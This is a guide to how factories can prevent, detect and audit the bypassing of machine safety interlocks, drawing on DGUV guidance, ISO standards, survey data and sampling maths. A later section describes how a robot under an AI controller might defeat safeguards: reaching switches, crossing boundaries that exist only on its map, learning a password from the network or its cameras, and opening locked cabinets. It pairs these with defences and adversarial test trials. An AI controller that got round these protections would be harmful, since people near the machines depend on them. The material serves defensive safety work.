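The mode has to fit the job closely. DGUV's *Handlungsempfehlungen*, the recommendations from the HVBG study, describes a firm that finished large moulds on a machining centre. The operator had to steer the cutter by hand into a recess that was hard to see through the window of the closed door. The cutter had to turn at 5,000 revolutions per minute or more to survive contact with the metal, but set-up mode allowed only 50. The machine met its standard, yet nobody could do this job without defeating the door switch. DGUV considered four remedies.

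| Remedy | Advantage | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that find the edges of the part | Door stays shut | New program for every one-off part; perhaps not accurate enough |
| Camera inside the machine | Door stays shut | Lens gets dirty; picture has no depth |
| Manual mode with an enabling device | Slower movement, which stops when the operator lets go | Expensive to add after purchase |
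| Observation mode without an enabling device | Operator has both hands free | More dangerous; allowed only if unavoidable |

The firm preferred the last option, which DGUV says achieves almost the same result as defeating the safeguard, but legally. DGUV wanted the firm to exhaust the camera and manual-mode options first. An enabling device doesn't help with some lathe work because the operator needs both hands to hold the emery board. A hand-controlled lathe is often better for such work.

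In the milling cell, a camera aimed at the gripper could show why castings slip, and fewer jams would remove most of the reason to bypass the door. Recovering the 80 hours a year that operators now lose at the door would help pay for both. According to DGUV, adding a mode that lowers the risk does not usually make the site legally responsible as a manufacturer. Specifying the mode before buying the machine is still cheaper, but only 56.3% of respondents to the IFA survey said their firms considered defeat when purchasing. The share was 34% for small firms and 65.2% for large ones.

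A new mode can also introduce a weakness. If it lets the arm move with the door open, anyone who can select it can use it to bypass the door safeguard. ISO 13849-1 now treats a mode selector that switches safety functions on or off as a safety function itself. The selector should require a key, and the site should keep that key away from robots and from workers who don't need the mode.

### Making defeat harder and easier to notice

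Some of the cheapest obstacles are parts the machine builder already has. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), the English edition of its guide for manufacturers, notes that switch makers supply single-use screws but machine builders usually don't fit them. A site can fit such screws itself. It can also collect any spare actuators in circulation and lock them away or destroy them, as a DGUV purchasing checklist advises.

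DGUV advises against permanently fixing switches that are likely to fail during the machine's life and would need quick replacement. Permanent fixing makes a broken switch harder to replace, which gives a production manager with a late order a new reason to run the machine without one.

Obstacles only delay defeat, so the site also needs a way to detect it. The main drawback of plausibility checks in the controls is false alarms. Suppose 10% of jams in the milling cell clear without anyone opening the door, for instance when a casting shakes loose. If the controls raise an alarm each time, the operator gets 1.5 false alarms per shift and will soon want the monitoring switched off. If they raise one only after three such jams in a row, a false alarm occurs about once in 74 shifts, but a real bypass can go unnoticed for an hour and a half.

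This check cannot work on a door that people rarely open, because a bypassed door and an unused one produce the same signal, so someone has to open the door as a test. *EN ISO 14119:2013*, the standard for guard interlocking devices, requires this test every month for performance level e and every twelve months for level d. It recommends that the controls prompt for the test and stop the machine if nobody does it or the door fails it.

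ISO chose these intervals to find faults that build up, and a year is a long time to leave a defeat in place. Suppose workers bypass a door once every five years on average and leave it that way until the next test. The door is then unprotected about 9% of the time with yearly tests and 0.8% with monthly ones. Workers who know the test date can restore the door beforehand, so scheduled tests are better at finding forgotten defeats than concealed ones.

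Fixed guards and cabinets need other signs of tampering. DGUV's guide requires that a fixed guard not stay in place once someone has undone its fasteners, so that a loose panel is obvious. A seal on the cabinet costs very little, but it fails if nobody checks its number against a list or if the spare seals are kept in an open drawer.

### What practitioners favour and what studies have measured

Respondents to the IFA survey could choose several measures that, in their opinion, do most to prevent defeat.

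| Measure | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Intelligent safeguards | 72.4% |
| Clear commitment by management | 66.9% |
| Safeguards that are harder to defeat | 53.5% |
| Tougher action after a defeat | 48.8% |
| Regular safety instruction | 43.8% |
| Safeguards that are easier to work with | 41.5% |
| Briefings on the machine | 36.8% |
| Machines that need less maintenance | 29.3% |

The top answer, intelligent safeguards (72.4%), is hard to interpret because DGUV uses the term for both controls that detect defeat and cameras that can tell a person from a machine. The cameras could remove a reason for defeat, because a worker would no longer have to operate a separate safeguard. The two answers closest to removing the motive, easier safeguards and less maintenance, did poorly, but when respondents wrote in their own words, their most common suggestion for manufacturers was to reduce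 the reasons for defeat.

Managers can easily announce a commitment to safeguards, but acting on it reduces output whenever a supervisor stops a machine. According to DGUV, IFA considers supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. Managers also have a personal interest in preventing defeat. After a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine, a court imposed a prison sentence and a fine on the management for tolerating the removal of its light barrier. Management commitment is not enough, however, if a machine cannot do the job safely.

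Researchers have collected many recommendations for preventing defeat but have measured the results of only a few. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* mentions 82 preventive recommendations from earlier literature. Better design, supervision, training and periodic inspection are among the most frequent, but how often experts recommend a measure is not evidence that it works.

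The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from small American metal shops. Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, tracked 160 of them for a year. Insurance consultants checked 12 randomly chosen machines in each shop, helped the owner draw up a plan, followed up after three and six months, and then checked another 12 chosen at random.

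| Share of checklist items present | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All machine safety items | 73% | 79% |
| Guards where the tool meets the work | 67% | 72% |
| Disconnectors that workers can lock | 88% | 92% |
| Lockout procedures | 8% | 33% |

The largest gain was in procedures, which are cheaper to improve than hardware. Shops that set up a safety committee of workers and managers during the year gained 10 points on the machine score, while shops that never had one gained 2. But owners who agreed to a committee might have bought guards anyway.

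The programme had no control group, and the consultants who ran it also did the scoring. The checklists recorded whether a safeguard was present, so a bypassed door switch could still raise the shop's score. The programme shows that visits and a plan probably lead small firms to install more protection, but not whether their workers defeat less of it.

A single site will struggle to answer that question alone. It would have to check about 430 machines before the change and another 430 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defeat rate from 10% to 5%. An insurer or a large manufacturer could check that many, and the results would be more useful than another opinion survey.

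### Protection against robots and saboteurs

Removing a worker's motive to defeat a safeguard has no effect on sabotage, because a saboteur does not care how quickly jams clear. It has some effect on robots, because an operator with a convenient door has no reason to order a robot to bypass it, and an AI controller is less likely to treat that door as an obstacle. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody appears to have tested these measures against robots.

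| Measure | Worker in a hurry | Saboteur | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe modes, fewer jams | Strong | None | Some, unless an attacker controls it |
| Management commitment | Strong | Weak | Only through the people who give it orders |
| Interlocks that are harder to defeat | Some | Delay | Delay, depending on skill and reach |
| Plausibility checks and tests | Some | Weak if harm comes quickly | Weak if harm comes quickly |
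| Locks and barriers | Some | Strong if the person has no key | Strong if it cannot open them |
| Separate, protected safety controller | Some | Strong against network attacks | Strong against its software, weak against its hands |
| Several separate stop points | Useful after a defeat | Strong | Strong |

Power isolation is hard to place outside the robots' reach because the required height for a disconnector's handle suits a humanoid as well as a person. The site therefore has to use distance or a barrier. A step keeps out most wheeled robots, but a robot with legs and hands can get through almost any passage that a person can use quickly. One solution is a second isolating switch further up the supply, in a switch room on a corridor that robots never use. This requires extra wiring, may cut power to neighbouring machines, and does not stop a robot running on its battery.

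Locks are cheaper, and a locked cabinet protects the safety controller and wiring as long as the key is not kept beside it. But emergency stop buttons have to remain accessible to everyone, so a lock can protect only the parts behind the buttons.

A zone that robots cannot enter protects everything inside it, but it takes up floor space and rules out any work the robots would have done there. If the boundary is only a line on the AI controller's map, the AI controller can send a robot across it. A fence is better, and so is a safety controller that monitors the robot's position and cuts motor power at the boundary, as long as the position signal is safety-rated. A robot stopped this way could block people's path, so the boundary should not cross the route to a stop button.

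The AI controller must also be unable to change the safety controller's settings. ISO 13849-1 allows only authorised people to set safety parameters through software and, by default, requires limits on remote access, because an operator elsewhere may not notice somebody in the danger zone. It has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. DGUV's checklist for manufacturers calls for a password or something similar. This is sensible protection against a curious operator, but weak against an AI controller if the password is in a file on the same network or a technician types it in front of the robot's cameras. A key switch inside the locked cabinet, which someone has to turn before the safety controller accepts any change, avoids both problems, but requires a technician's visit for every adjustment.

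If a machine is designed to stop when it loses a signal, most crude tampering will only cause downtime. Radio dropouts will also stop the machine and reduce production somewhat, and this kind of stop is not enough on its own where losing power is dangerous.

Several stop buttons help only if they are independent of each other. Suppose robots block each of three buttons 10% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three are blocked 0.1% of the time, but that could rise to as much as 10% if one network fault halts the whole fleet in the aisles. The buttons should therefore be in different directions and on separate wiring, and at least one should be where robots do not go.

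If a site with capable robots can afford only one improvement, it should probably choose a stop for the cell in such a place. That stop works no matter which safeguard has failed or who disabled it. The next priority is the robots' own stops, starting with a check that no stop command depends on the AI controller.

### Setting pass criteria

The site should decide what counts as a pass before each test, because people who have just paid for a new interlock will be inclined to accept any result. The numbers in the table are suggestions, and a dangerous machine may need stricter ones.

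| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Unannounced audit | No defeated safeguard on 59 randomly chosen machines |
| Fault insertion | Machine stops or stays stopped within the specified time, and cannot restart if the design calls for a lockout |
| Timed drill | Every participant stops the machine within ten seconds, even with the nearest stop blocked |
| Reach trial | Robot's hand, with the longest tool on site, stays 20 centimetres or more from every protected part |
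| Opening trial | Robot fails in all 20 attempts, each lasting longer than the site needs to notice and respond |

### Auditing without notice

If an inspector checks 30 randomly chosen machines and finds no defeat, the site may still have a defeat rate of nearly 10%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* machines are all intact is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

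*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 machines this gives 9.5%, and dividing 3 by the number of machines gives nearly the same answer. A site with the 10% rate of permanent defeat from the IFA survey would pass such an audit about one time in 24, so a clean result suggests that the site is better than average but doesn't show by how much.

| Highest rate compatible with no defeats | Machines to check |
|---|---|
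| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single defeat among 30 machines raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%. Checking most of the machines at a small site gives a better estimate for that day, but is weaker evidence about the next month. If a site has 40 machines and all 30 of those checked are intact, we can say with the same confidence that at most two of the other ten are defeated.

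The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every defeat. If the inspector misses one in five, the limit for 30 clean machines rises to about 12%. Training can help. DGUV lends companies a demonstration model, with an instructor, to teach people to spot defeated interlocks.

Short defeats are the hardest to catch. An inspector who arrives at a random moment has a 2% chance of catching a worker who bypasses a door for ten minutes in an eight-hour shift. Thirty such visits would have only a 47% chance of catching the worker at least once.

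### Inserting faults

In fault insertion, testers simulate a fault and check whether the machine stops as its designer intended. ISO has moved the validation clauses from ISO 13849-2 to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, though many people still call fault insertion "validation to ISO 13849-2". The draft of part 2 keeps the lists of faults, so an assessor may need both documents.

Becker's *Validation of machines under consideration of the new EN ISO 13849-2* gives a worked example for an assembly machine with an interlocked guard. For each of eleven faults, it lists how the controls should detect the fault, what the machine should do and how to simulate the fault. When testers simulate a switch contact that fails to open when the guard opens, two control units must each stop the motor by a separate route and prevent a restart. One fault in the motor's drive remains undetected while the guard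 is open, but the second route keeps the motor still, so the test should not require the controls to detect every fault immediately. Becker also recommends that the testers be independent of the designers where possible.

The criteria for each fault should come from the manufacturer's specification. Under the 2023 edition, the specification must state what triggers the safety function, how the machine must react and how quickly, what happens if energy is lost, and when the machine may restart. If the specification allows 0.8 seconds for a stop, an arm that stops after 1 second has failed.

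Functional safety leaves out outside interference (DGUV, 2024), so a normal test plan will not include a person who disables both channels of a safeguard. A competent tester can add this case by taking one whole safeguard out of service in a cleared area. The machine passes if another stop still halts it and somebody notices that the safeguard is out within a time the site has set.

Every simulated fault defeats a safeguard until someone removes it. Testers should number each item they attach, count the items at the end, and then check that each safeguard works before anyone restarts production.

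### Drills and robot trials

A timed drill starts when the leader calls out a danger and ends when the machine stops. Some participants should be new employees or night-shift workers. In some runs, a cart or a switched-off robot should block the nearest button without warning, because people easily underestimate the time lost in turning back. Someone who walks towards the milling cell's door for two seconds before heading for the western button would narrowly miss a ten-second limit. Ten successful drills are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

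Robot trials should begin with the powered-off reach check used for the robot's own stop button, applied to every protected part. Measurements are stronger evidence than attempts because they can show that a switch is out of the robot's reach however many times it tries. The site should measure from every spot where the robot can stand, and include any tool or box it could use.

If the robot can reach a lock or cover, a trial should test whether the robot can open it. The trial should use a disconnected copy of the cabinet or door, never the protection that people rely on. Everyone should stay outside the robot's reach, and a supervisor should hold a stop control that does not depend on the AI controller. The robot should make some attempts autonomously and others under the control of a skilled remote operator, who stands in for an attacker. Even if all 20 of 20 attempts fail, the true success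 rate could still be as high as 14%. The time the robot needs also matters. A cabinet that takes 25 minutes to open is adequate if somebody passes every ten minutes and would intervene, but not if the hall is empty all night.

A test that uses a fixed list of attempts to defeat a safeguard is too easy to pass. Riemersma (2022) reports that DIAS, a project on vehicle tampering, set out to write a test protocol for approving new models. The team came to doubt that this was the most effective approach, because a protocol is fixed and predictable while people who tamper look for new ways around it. At a factory, someone who did not design the protection should choose what the robot tries and change it from one trial to the next. The site should also restrict access to the detailed results, because they could help a saboteur.

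A pass applies only to the robot as it was when tested. New control software alone can greatly improve a robot's skill, so the site should repeat the opening trial after every major software update. It should repeat the reach trial whenever the robot gets a new arm, gripper or route.
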